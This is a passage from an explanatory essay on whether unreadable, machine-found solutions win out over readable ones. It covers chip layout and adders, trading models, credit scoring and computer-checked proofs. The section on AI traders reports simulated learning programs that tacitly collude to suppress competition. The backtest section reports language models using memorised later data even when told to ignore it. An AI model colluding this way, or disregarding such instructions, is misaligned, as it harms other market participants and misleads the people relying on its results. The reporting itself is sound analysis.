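The version on the left takes three steps in sequence, while the one on the right takes two because the circuit can work out both brackets at once. But an adder also needs the carries out of the first two and first three positions, and providing all the carries takes four combining units on the right and three on the left. The designer therefore has to trade area for speed, and there are many ways to do so. For 32-bit numbers, *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit of about 2^465 possible arrangements.

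The learning agent designs an adder by starting from a standard arrangement and adding or removing one combining unit at a time. After each move, a program repairs the arrangement so that the adder may be slow or large but always adds correctly. Design software then turns the arrangement into gates and optimises them, and the agent receives a reward for any reduction in area or delay.

The 64-bit adders took up 12 to 20% less area than the best earlier designs at medium speeds, and up to 30.2% less at high speed. For 32-bit adders, the reduction was mostly 2 to 8%, and at most 16%. The earlier designs included regular textbook arrangements and ones that other search programs had found. Roy and colleagues then tested seven of their adders with a commercial design tool, on an industrial 8-nanometre process they had not used in training. Their adders had less area and delay than the tool's own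 at every speed target except the tightest.

NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that its best 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than a leading commercial tool's adder with the same delay. That saving applies only to the adder. If adders filled 2% of a chip, the chip would shrink by half a percent. Training for the 64-bit adder took more than 32,000 GPU hours, which is affordable for a company that will manufacture the design millions of times. NVIDIA says its Hopper processors contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, told an audience in 2026 that the system produces "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with", according to PC Gamer.

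One of the paper's experiments shows why a strange design should not be admired just for being strange. The team trained some agents on a simple formula for area and delay instead of on the output of the design software. These agents' adders beat every rival by the formula, but once the software had turned the designs into real gates, an arrangement that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 could be both smaller and faster.

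A lecturer can explain the pattern of Sklansky's adder in a few minutes. It splits the number in half, solves both halves, and combines them. PrefixRL's best adders are irregular. An engineer can still trace any carry through one, but would struggle to explain why a given unit is there. Few engineers need to, because the hardware description they work with still contains only `a + b`.

### The AlphaChip dispute

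A floorplan fixes where a chip's large blocks go, such as its memories. Engineers call these blocks macros, and a poor arrangement lengthens the wires and slows the chip. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system, later named AlphaChip, could produce floorplans in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". It places macros one at a time on a grid. When all of them are down, it receives a single score:

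$$\text{reward}=-(\text{wire length}+\lambda\cdot\text{density}+\gamma\cdot\text{congestion})$$

The weights λ and γ set how much crowding matters. The score stands in for the chip's final speed, power and area, which take much longer to compute.

Researchers dispute whether this works better than older methods. One older method, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but also accepts some harmful changes early on to avoid getting stuck. A 2022 study inside Google found that a well-implemented version beat AlphaChip's method. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's software and reached a similar conclusion. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design algorithms, cross-checked the published results and concluded that the method did worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software.

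Google's researchers replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first. They also said that the group had used too little computing power, might have stopped training too early, and had tested on outdated manufacturing processes, and that its work had not been peer reviewed.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) reran the tests to meet these objections. The group started from the pre-trained model Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended training, used more computers and tested 7-nanometre designs. Annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computation. A new method can also look impressive simply because nobody has tuned the old one. After the group improved its annealing program, it scored up to 26% better than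 the previous version in the same time on a quarter of the hardware.

The dispute over AlphaChip remains unsettled. Cheng and colleagues tested the original method and deliberately left out a newer option that combines it with another placement program. They could not test it on Google's own chips because neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully public as of November 2025. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was still citing AlphaChip as a success in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. Chen, Xue and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei, who are not part of the dispute, write in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) that learning-based placers often fall short of expert layouts. They blame the score used in training, since most of these systems train mainly to shorten wires. The public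 evidence shows that AlphaChip is usable, but not that it is better than a good engineer.

### What sign-off checks, and where it stops

A chip factory will accept a bizarre layout as readily as a tidy one if it passes sign-off. Four of the sign-off checks don't depend on how the design looks or who made it.

*Design-rule checking* measures the shapes to make sure wires are wide enough and far enough apart for the factory to print them reliably. Nvidia uses such a checker to train NVCell, which lays out small reusable cells. The checker flags violations, and a learning agent earns a reward for each one it removes, as *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains.

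In *layout-versus-schematic checking*, software identifies the transistors from the shapes in the layout, traces the wires between them, and compares the resulting network with the one the designers intended.

*Equivalence checking* compares the gates with the hardware description. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many to test. So the software models a circuit that outputs 1 whenever the adder and `a + b` disagree, and tries to prove that no input can produce a 1.

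*Timing analysis* adds up the delays along each path between two registers, the circuits that store a value at each tick of the clock:

$$\text{slack}=\text{clock period}-\text{path delay}-\text{setup time}$$

Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds, and a signal takes 940 to reach the receiving register, where it must hold steady for 30 before the next tick. That leaves 30 picoseconds of slack, so the path passes. If heat slows the path by 5%, the delay becomes 987 and the slack −17, so the register may store the wrong value. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for hot and cold chips, high and low voltages, and fast and slow batches of silicon.

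PrefixRL's adders can go through all four checks, but Thompson's circuit could not. It has loops and no clock, so timing analysis would have no start or end point to measure between. Standard design software would also delete the cell whose output goes nowhere, because it does nothing in a digital model. The checks therefore exclude tricks that depend on unmodelled physics, along with any benefit they bring.

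Radio chips fall in between. Design rules apply to a pixelated structure as to any other metal. But a schematic can only show the structure as a box with certain scattering parameters, and the layout check can confirm what the box connects to, but not whether the metal has those parameters. Engineers check that through simulation and measurement, which cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. An amplifier could meet its target across the whole specified band but oscillate at a frequency outside it if the search didn't penalise that.

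Safety margins raise a similar problem. Dally says that PrefixRL is meant to produce an adder that "barely meets timing", which is safe if the timing target already includes a margin. Human analog designers often add margin by habit, for example by using symmetrical layouts that cancel out temperature effects. An automated search will use up any margin that the score doesn't protect. The results aren't necessarily fragile, however. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering reports in *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* that its inverse-designed devices keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations. Thompson's ten-chip proposal would have included that kind of tolerance in the score.

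No check recovers the reasons for a design. Chen and colleagues note that experts arrange macros to avoid notches and dead space, and that nobody has reduced this skill to a formula. So they trained a model on 50 layouts made with an expert's help to rank the expert's position for each block above a random one. Its layouts for the designs it had trained on were about as good as the expert's. The method preserves the expert's taste but not the reasons behind it, so a new engineer couldn't learn from the model why a memory sits in the corner. This problem is older than AI, since the expert had not written the reasons down either.

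### AI agents as chip designers

By late 2026, AI agents were also writing hardware descriptions, the layer that engineers do read. The start-up Verkor gave an agent system a 219-word specification, and in 12 hours the system designed a complete 1.48-gigahertz processor. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* compares the processor to a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Verkor tested the design in simulation and did not have it made.

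Architect Labs, another start-up, went further in November and announced a new kind of processor, Frostbite. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports the company's figures. People chose 25 test programs, and the agents could tune their design on ten of them. Frostbite was 6.02 times as efficient as a conventional core on those ten and 3.83 times as efficient on the other 15. The conventional core was a simple one, like those phones use for background tasks. The power figures come from models because nobody has manufactured the chip. Frostbite also can't run existing software.

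The agents based Frostbite on interaction nets, in which a program runs by repeatedly rewriting pairs of connected nodes. The idea was published in 1990, so an engineer can look it up. The agents also wrote a 141-page specification, but the team deleted it after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. Swarms of agents then proposed changes and tested them against a software model of the chip. This produced a feature that nobody had requested, in which idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbours and switch off if there is none.

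*AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT method for training a small model to design analog circuits at least as well as the largest language models do.

The big chipmakers are more cautious. NVCell now redesigns Nvidia's 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells overnight on one GPU whenever the manufacturing process changes, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. Nvidia says the cells match or beat the human versions. But Dally says designing a whole GPU from a prompt remains a distant goal. Verification is the longest stage at Nvidia, and his team is trying to shorten it with AI. Sign-off won't catch a mistake in the hardware description itself, so errors will collect there if agents write descriptions faster than people can examine them.

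### Did the unreadable chips win by being unreadable?

In the case of PrefixRL, competition did select against designs humans can read, though only within the adder. Its circuits are in mass-produced chips, and they lack the patterns that made older adders easy to explain. Roy and colleagues put both kinds through the same design software, which gave a rare measurement of how much area legibility takes. At middling speeds, the older kind of 64-bit adder needed at least 12 to 20% more area. A legible adder may need less extra area than that, since nobody seems to have searched for the most regular adder that comes close to the best one. The loss of legibility is small for the people involved, who already worked at a higher level, writing `a + b`.

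The radio chips may be a more serious case, because they have no equivalent of `a + b` that a compiler-like tool can translate and check. They are clearly harder to follow than coils and other templates, but it is less clear that they win for that reason. Most of the time saved comes from automation, and an automated search restricted to familiar templates might save nearly as much. The gains in bandwidth and efficiency are more likely to depend on the freedom to use any shape. To find out, someone would have to give the same search program the same target twice, once with templates only and once with free pixels, and measure both chips. There is also little evidence so far that these designs are spreading, since the examples are prototypes rather than products.

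Google uses AlphaChip, but in public tests it loses to human experts and to simulated annealing, so it has no demonstrated advantage whose cause we could look for. Neither AlphaChip nor annealing can explain why it puts a block where it does, so a win by either program would be little evidence about legibility.

Thompson's circuit is the reverse. He made a good argument that it was so compact because he had dropped the rules that keep circuits understandable, yet thirty years later engineers still build digital chips around clocks and separate modules. A manufacturer has to sell millions of chips that work in both heat and cold, and the rules that make a circuit understandable also make its behavior predictable.

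## Backtests and model contests: opaque against simple models in trading and credit

Traders can't measure what a model will earn next year the way a chip designer can measure a circuit before anyone buys it, so they use a *backtest*. They run the model on past prices as if it had been trading at the time and add up what it would have made. Nearly all the public evidence on whether opaque trading models beat simple ones comes from backtests, which can go wrong in several ways.

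### How a backtest can mislead

The usual yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's profits with how bumpy they are:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio}=\frac{\text{average return above a safe investment's}}{\text{standard deviation of that return}}$$

From 1931 to 2020, the American stock market's annual Sharpe ratio was about 0.5. If a researcher tries 1,000 unrelated, worthless trading rules on ten years of data, the best will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 1 by luck alone, twice the market's. This is overfitting. Learning algorithms are prone to it because fitting a model amounts to searching through a huge number of rules. Researchers guard against it by fitting a model on earlier years and testing it "out of sample" on later ones. The test becomes less reliable if they use the results to adjust the model and then test it again on the same years.

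Trading costs are another problem. A strategy that earns 0.6% a month before costs but replaces its whole portfolio every month loses half its profit if each replacement costs 0.3%.

Markets also adapt. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors of stock returns. Profits were 26% lower in the years after each study's data ended, and 58% lower once the study was in print. Overfitting can explain the first drop. The further drop suggests that investors read the papers and traded the profits away. *Algometrics* (2026), a paper on forecasting in markets full of algorithms, adds that a model's own trades can change the prices it predicts. An ordinary backtest assumes that those trades would not have affected prices.

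### Neural networks that rank stocks

The best-known comparison, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), covers nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. For each stock and month, the models received more than 900 signals, built from 94 company characteristics, eight economic variables and the company's industry. The researchers fitted the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose settings, and tested on the last 30, refitting every year with new data.

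They scored forecasts by how much they reduced the squared error compared with always predicting a return of zero:

| Method | Reduction in squared error, monthly returns |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on all the signals | −3.46% |
| Linear regression on three signals | 0.16% |
| Linear regression on a few combinations of the signals | 0.26 to 0.27% |
| Collections of decision trees | 0.33 to 0.34% |
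| Neural networks | 0.33 to 0.40% |

These numbers are tiny because monthly returns are mostly noise, but small forecast errors average out across thousands of stocks. Before trading costs, a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest neural-network forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the same portfolio built on the three-signal regression.

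The need for a readable rule does not explain the whole difference. The three signals were a company's size, its book value relative to its share price, and its recent returns, and a modeller who wanted a readable rule could do better. Combining signals linearly closes nearly half the gap in forecast accuracy. According to *Algometrics*, later work with decision trees has matched deep networks while being easier to interpret, and other studies find that machine-learning profits are sensitive to realistic restrictions on trading.

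The networks were also partly interpretable, since all the methods relied mainly on the same signals, such as recent price trends, how easily a stock trades and how much its price moves. But people can't easily read how a network with more than 30,000 parameters combines these signals.

### 12,000 predictors and 12 months of data

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue from a mathematical proof that simple models badly understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In a 2025 slide deck, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly tells analysts to use as many parameters as they can compute. If that is right, people who insist on a short formula are giving up returns they could have earned.

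Their main experiment forecasts the American stock market's return one month ahead from 15 familiar variables, including interest rates, dividend yields and the market's latest return. The researchers multiply the variables by random weights, add them up and take the sine of the result. Doing this again with new weights produces another predictor, so 15 variables can become 12,000. The model then forecasts the return as

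$$\hat R_{t+1}=\beta_1S_{1,t}+\beta_2S_{2,t}+\dots+\beta_PS_{P,t}$$

where the $S$ terms are the new predictors and $P$ is how many there are. It learns the coefficients $\beta$ from only the last 12 months, by minimising

$$\text{average squared error}+z\,(\beta_1^2+\dots+\beta_P^2)$$

The second term, called shrinkage, penalises large coefficients, and $z$ sets how heavily.

Once a model has more parameters than months of data, adding more can make its forecasts less volatile, contrary to the usual textbook warning. With 12 parameters and 12 months, exactly one set of coefficients fits the past perfectly, and it is usually extreme. With more than 12 parameters, many sets fit perfectly, and the penalty picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Suppose the model learns from a single month, when the return is 2% and every predictor equals 1. The coefficient is 2 with one predictor, 0.5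 each with four, and 0.02 each with 100. If each predictor is independently equally likely to be 1 or −1 in a later, unrelated month, the standard deviation of the forecast is $2/\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the number of predictors. It falls from 2 with one predictor to 1 with four and 0.2 with 100. Kelly and colleagues argue that adding parameters also lets the model approximate the true relationship more closely, which raises profits.

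In the backtest, the largest models reached a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and most of the profit did not come from simply owning the market. The result was surprising because interest rates and dividend yields barely move in 12 months, and economists had assumed that learning anything from them takes decades of data.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the result differently. When a regression has more predictors than observations and almost no explicit penalty, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in its training data, which here means the last 12 monthly returns. Each month's weight depends mainly on how closely its conditions resemble today's. With thousands of sine-type predictors, the similarity between two months is approximately

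$$e^{-2d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between their 15 original variables. A month at distance 0.2 has a similarity of 0.92, and one at distance 1 has 0.14. Since most of the variables change slowly, the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore buys after recent gains, a strategy known as momentum. When the variables jump around, every past month looks dissimilar, and the model takes smaller positions.

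Nagel wrote a rule with the same two features:

$$\text{position}\propto\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{12}{78}r_t+\frac{11}{78}r_{t-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{78}r_{t-11}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the latest month's return and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the 15 variables have varied over the year. After adjusting for risk, this rule did slightly better than the 12,000-predictor model. Controlling for the rule removed about two thirds of the complex model's excess profit, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

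To test whether the complex model had discovered momentum from the data, Nagel altered the historical returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from its data should have started betting against recent gains, but this one kept betting on them and lost money. He also replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but lacked most of the originals' predictive information, and the profits hardly changed. Nearly all the strategy's historical gains came before the 1970s.

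In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that such challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. According to a Seoul National University slide deck, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they call Nagel's rule a "distillation" of the complex model and think that changing only the returns proves little. They also report that fake predictors with the same persistence lose their forecasting power, which conflicts with Nagel's result.

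Another objection is that the benefit of complexity disappears if researchers average the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance, as Buncic found in work that Nagel summarises. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes "complex" harder to equate with "unreadable", because each of the simple models could be readable.

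The newest evidence supports the critics. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the original model had no constant term, so it could not simply forecast an average return. They added one and centred the predictors. They also chose the penalty at each date using only the data available then, because a penalty chosen from the full history would use information that a real trader lacked. In 48% of months, this procedure selected the heaviest penalty available, which nearly eliminates the predictors' effect on the forecast. The model had 12,000 coefficients but typically behaved as if it had about two and a half. Its forecasts were close to the average return of the past year.

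Guo and colleagues then matched returns with blocks of predictors from randomly chosen periods, which should destroy any real forecasting power. About two thirds of these scrambled versions had higher Sharpe ratios than the unscrambled model. From 1975 to 2020, the complex models had Sharpe ratios of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for an investor who held the market.

The reversal test seems the hardest to answer, because if a model had learned momentum from its data, its predictions should change when momentum disappears. None of this refutes complex models in general. Nagel accepts that longer histories, or data on thousands of separate stocks, could give them more to learn from. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) tries to calculate a minimum for how much true predictability a model has missed for lack of data. But in the experiment that made "the virtue of complexity" famous, a one-line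 formula does as well as the model with 12,000 parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether people can understand what a model does.

### Language models that have read the ending

Large language models bring a new difficulty to backtests because their training text may cover what happened after the test date. A fund might test a model by having it choose shares using news from January 2020. If the model's training text runs to 2024, it includes accounts of the pandemic and the crash.

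Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall exact values of important economic variables from before their training data ended. Telling the models to ignore later information did not stop them from using it. Hiding company names did not reliably help either, because the models could often identify the company from a few clues.

The safe way to test a model is on news published after its training ended, but that leaves very little data. It takes about four years of returns to show, by the usual statistical standard, that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 does better than chance, and by then its developer will have replaced the model several times.

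A language model can also write a paragraph of reasons for every trade. These are after-the-fact explanations unless someone shows that they drove the decision, even though they make the model look far more legible than a table of coefficients. A model whose training data included a crash can easily find a warning sign in the news from the month before.

### Credit scoring

Lenders can compare models more easily than traders can. When another lender discovers a formula, borrowers don't change their behaviour much, and after a couple of years the lender knows who repaid. Lenders can also use different models to make predictions for the same people.

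In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, helped organise the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Entrants received 23 facts about each of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments. The organisers wanted teams to build a black box and then explain it. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* reports that one team instead submitted a model that people could read from the start.

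Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, describe the contest from that team's side. In early tests, deep neural networks and simpler models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was within the sampling error, so the team saw no reason to build an opaque model. The team did not win the contest, but FICO gave it a separate award.

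Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe the entry. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as those about missed payments. Within each group, every fact contributes points, and the points become a small risk score. The model then weighs the ten scores to get an overall risk:

$$\text{risk}=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{10}w_j\,\text{score}_j\Big)$$

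The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A loan officer can see which group raised an applicant's risk, then look inside that group for the reason. The model is a small neural network, but each unit in the middle has a name and a limited role. Chen and colleagues found it as accurate as other neural networks.

Rudin and Radin object that people usually pose the choice as if the more accurate model had to be the opaque one, an assumption the credit contest gave reason to doubt. They describe a conference audience that had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing the patient and a robot that had a 2% chance but could not explain itself. Almost everyone chose the robot, but the question had not offered an equally safe robot that could explain itself.

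One contest can't show how often that assumption is false. The blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), on skeptric, calls the article hyperbolic for suggesting that interpretable models always do as well. It supports Rudin's more careful claim, which covers only data with meaningful columns. FICO's data fit that description because somebody had already turned each person's financial history into facts such as the number of months since the last missed payment. That preparation solved much of the problem for every model.

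The size of the contest matters too. If a model is right about 73% of the time, a test on 2,000 people measures its accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point, so a half-point advantage could easily go undetected. A lender with ten million customers would detect that advantage clearly and make 50,000 more correct predictions.

*Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021) compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with several newer ones on a large Spanish bank's loan data. The newer methods generally predicted default better, although the most complex were not always the best. Alonso and Carbó estimated that a bank using XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, could hold 12.4 to 17% less regulatory capital than one using a simpler regression. This saving goes to the bank and does not show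 that fewer loans would go bad. The estimate also compares XGBoost with a conventional regression, so a carefully built readable model like the contest entry might close some of the gap.

So the gap between opaque and simple models is close to zero when there are a few dozen meaningful variables, a modest number of cases and a lot of chance in the outcome. It is more likely to matter when a lender has millions of cases, when variables interact in many ways, or when the inputs are raw, unsummarised records. Even then, the lender has to weigh the gain against being unable to give reasons for its decisions. FICO's account of testing machine learning for credit scores notes that American lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

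### Traders that learn to hold back

When several learning programs trade in the same market, they may together behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of them.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. A few traders know something about an asset's true value. Others buy and sell at random, and whoever sets the price cannot tell the two groups apart. The more of an underpriced asset the informed traders buy, the faster its price rises and the less they make on each unit.

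In a simplified version with two traders, each is tempted to buy more than is best for the pair. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If both buy 2.5 units, the price rises by $5 and each earns $12.50. But if one buys 2.5, the other can earn $14.06 by buying 3.75. When both act on this temptation, they end up buying 3.33 units each and earning $11.11, less than if both had held back. Outsiders are better off when the traders compete, because the price moves $6.67 toward the asset's true value instead of $5.

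The simulated traders used Q-learning, a basic form of learning from rewards. Each keeps a table with an estimate, $Q$, of how profitable every order size $x$ is in every market situation $s$. After a trade it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\,\big[\text{profit}+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\big]$$

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, ρ sets how much future profit counts, and $s'$ is the next situation. The formula has no term for other traders, yet Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to hold back and earn more than they would under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

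They did this in two ways. When random trading was light and prices did not yet reflect much information, an unusually large price movement signaled that somebody had bought too much. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively, which made cheating unprofitable. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

When random trading was heavy, prices no longer revealed cheating, but the programs still kept their orders small because of a shared mistake. If a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck early on, the program lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and rarely tries them again, so it never discovers that they are profitable on average. Programs that learn the same way tend to make this mistake together. In discussion slides that share the paper's title, Yang (2025) describes this as a contest between two economic theories, one based on price triggers and the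 other on traders who know only what they have experienced.

An inspector who read the programs' source code would find a short learning rule and an instruction to make money, but no messages to rivals and no line about punishment. The learned tables would reveal more. In the price-trigger case, the inspector could look up what a program does after a surprising price movement, or feed it one and watch. In the other case, the tables would show only a cautious trader. The inspector would need to know what larger orders would really have earned to discover that the caution was a mistake, and would also need data on the other traders to see that it was suppressing competition. A real trading system would probably use a neural network instead of a table, so the inspector would have to rely mainly on experiments.

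As with the two Amazon sellers' pricing rules, requiring legible code would not have prevented the outcome.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so there can be none without agreement or intent. That may well matter in court, but the people on the other side of the trades get a worse price whatever the practice is called. A better reason for caution is that this happened in a simulation, where a few similar programs had a very long time to learn. Real traders use different methods, and new competitors can enter when profits are high.

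### Which models survive

Backtests can show that an opaque model would have made money, but competition selects among the models firms use, and firms seldom disclose those. A fund with a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it secret. Public research therefore probably overrepresents strategies that never worked, have stopped working, or weren't worth hiding. Kelly, who works at both Yale and the investment firm AQR, notes in his slides that AQR "may or may not apply similar investment techniques".

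Market share is also weak evidence on whether opaque models beat simple ones. Slides that Dou and colleagues presented in 2023 cite 2017 estimates that algorithm-based hedge funds accounted for about 27% of equity trading by investors and controlled more than 30% of hedge-fund assets. Those figures are evidence that algorithms have displaced human traders, but an algorithm can be as readable as a comparison of two moving averages.

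If opaque models were only slightly better, investors would also take a very long time to notice. Suppose two funds have true Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.4, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. An investor would need about 80 years of results to be reasonably sure which was better. Over a normal career, which fund grew would depend on luck, fees and salesmanship. A gap as large as the one Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported would show up in perhaps 10 or 15 years, if it survived trading costs.

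Firms could still choose opaque models because they are harder to copy, even if they are no more accurate. A departing employee can remember Nagel's formula but not 30,000 parameters, and a rival who sees only some of the trades will struggle to reconstruct them. Profits tend to fall once other people know about a strategy, so an unreadable model could be worth more than an equally accurate readable one, and competition would then select against legibility. Rudin argues in IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* that sellers of risk scores have a similar motive.

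We don't know how often secrecy leads funds to choose opaque models. A fund can also keep a simple rule secret by locking it in a safe, having staff sign contracts and splitting the work so that few people know all of it. The owner of an opaque model can't see how it works either, and may be unable to tell a run of bad luck from a strategy that has stopped working. To find out whether secrecy outweighs this drawback, someone would have to compare the models that funds kept with those they dropped, using records that only the funds and perhaps their regulators hold.

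## Case reports from mathematics: proofs that are checked but not understood

Mathematicians get credit for a proof only by making it public, and other mathematicians then argue openly about whether they can follow it. Mathematics therefore has a record, starting in 1976, of how the profession reacted each time somebody produced a proof too long to read. Trading has no such record, because a hedge fund can profit from a model for years without showing it to anyone. For most of the period since 1976, unreadable proofs were at a disadvantage.

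### Three proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then worked for more than a thousand hours to show that each arrangement could be shrunk, leaving an even smaller map that still needed five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours. People could check the outline but not the computer's cases, and many mathematicians were unhappy with that. A later team cut the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version verified by Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

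Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but had not been able to check all the computer calculations and were too exhausted to continue. The journal published the paper anyway, in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to have computers check every step, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

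The longest of the three proofs settles whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Their program ruled these out in large batches and produced a 200-terabyte record of its reasoning, which another program checked. Nobody knows why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825, and there may be no explanation short enough for a person to understand.

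In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, attributed the unhappiness about the four-colour proof to a desire to understand why the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right. *Canonization and the Overhang* (2026) quotes a well-known line of his on the subject: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

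Thurston drew part of his evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, but few people could follow his write-ups. Other mathematicians left the subject because they thought he would soon finish it, although plenty remained to be done. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining how he thought, and a community grew around the ideas.

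Hales (2026), by contrast, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true and may never read the proof, but someone who wants to prove the next theorem usually needs to understand the proof as well.

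Formal checking can also help people understand. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check one of his own proofs because he had small lingering doubts about it. According to Lean (2026), a slide deck on the language's website, Johan Commelin's team confirmed the proof with minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze said that Lean had been an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Unlike the proof of November 2026, that project began with a person's written argument.

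### A proof released as code

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For any number $s$ greater than 1,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\dots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of those other points have real part ½.

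Each of those zeros adds a wave to the error in estimates of how many primes there are up to $x$. The wave's height grows roughly like $x^\sigma$, where σ is the real part of the zero. When $x$ is a trillion, $x^{0.5}$ is a million and $x^{0.6}$ is about 16 million, so a single zero with σ above 0.5 would eventually make the primes far less regular than Riemann expected.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. As *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts, he posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no paper. In the note, he explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding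 the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. The archive is about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and only one of its files has any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post sets out four questions people need to ask before they trust a Lean proof, especially one written by AI, and the Lean community used them as its checklist.

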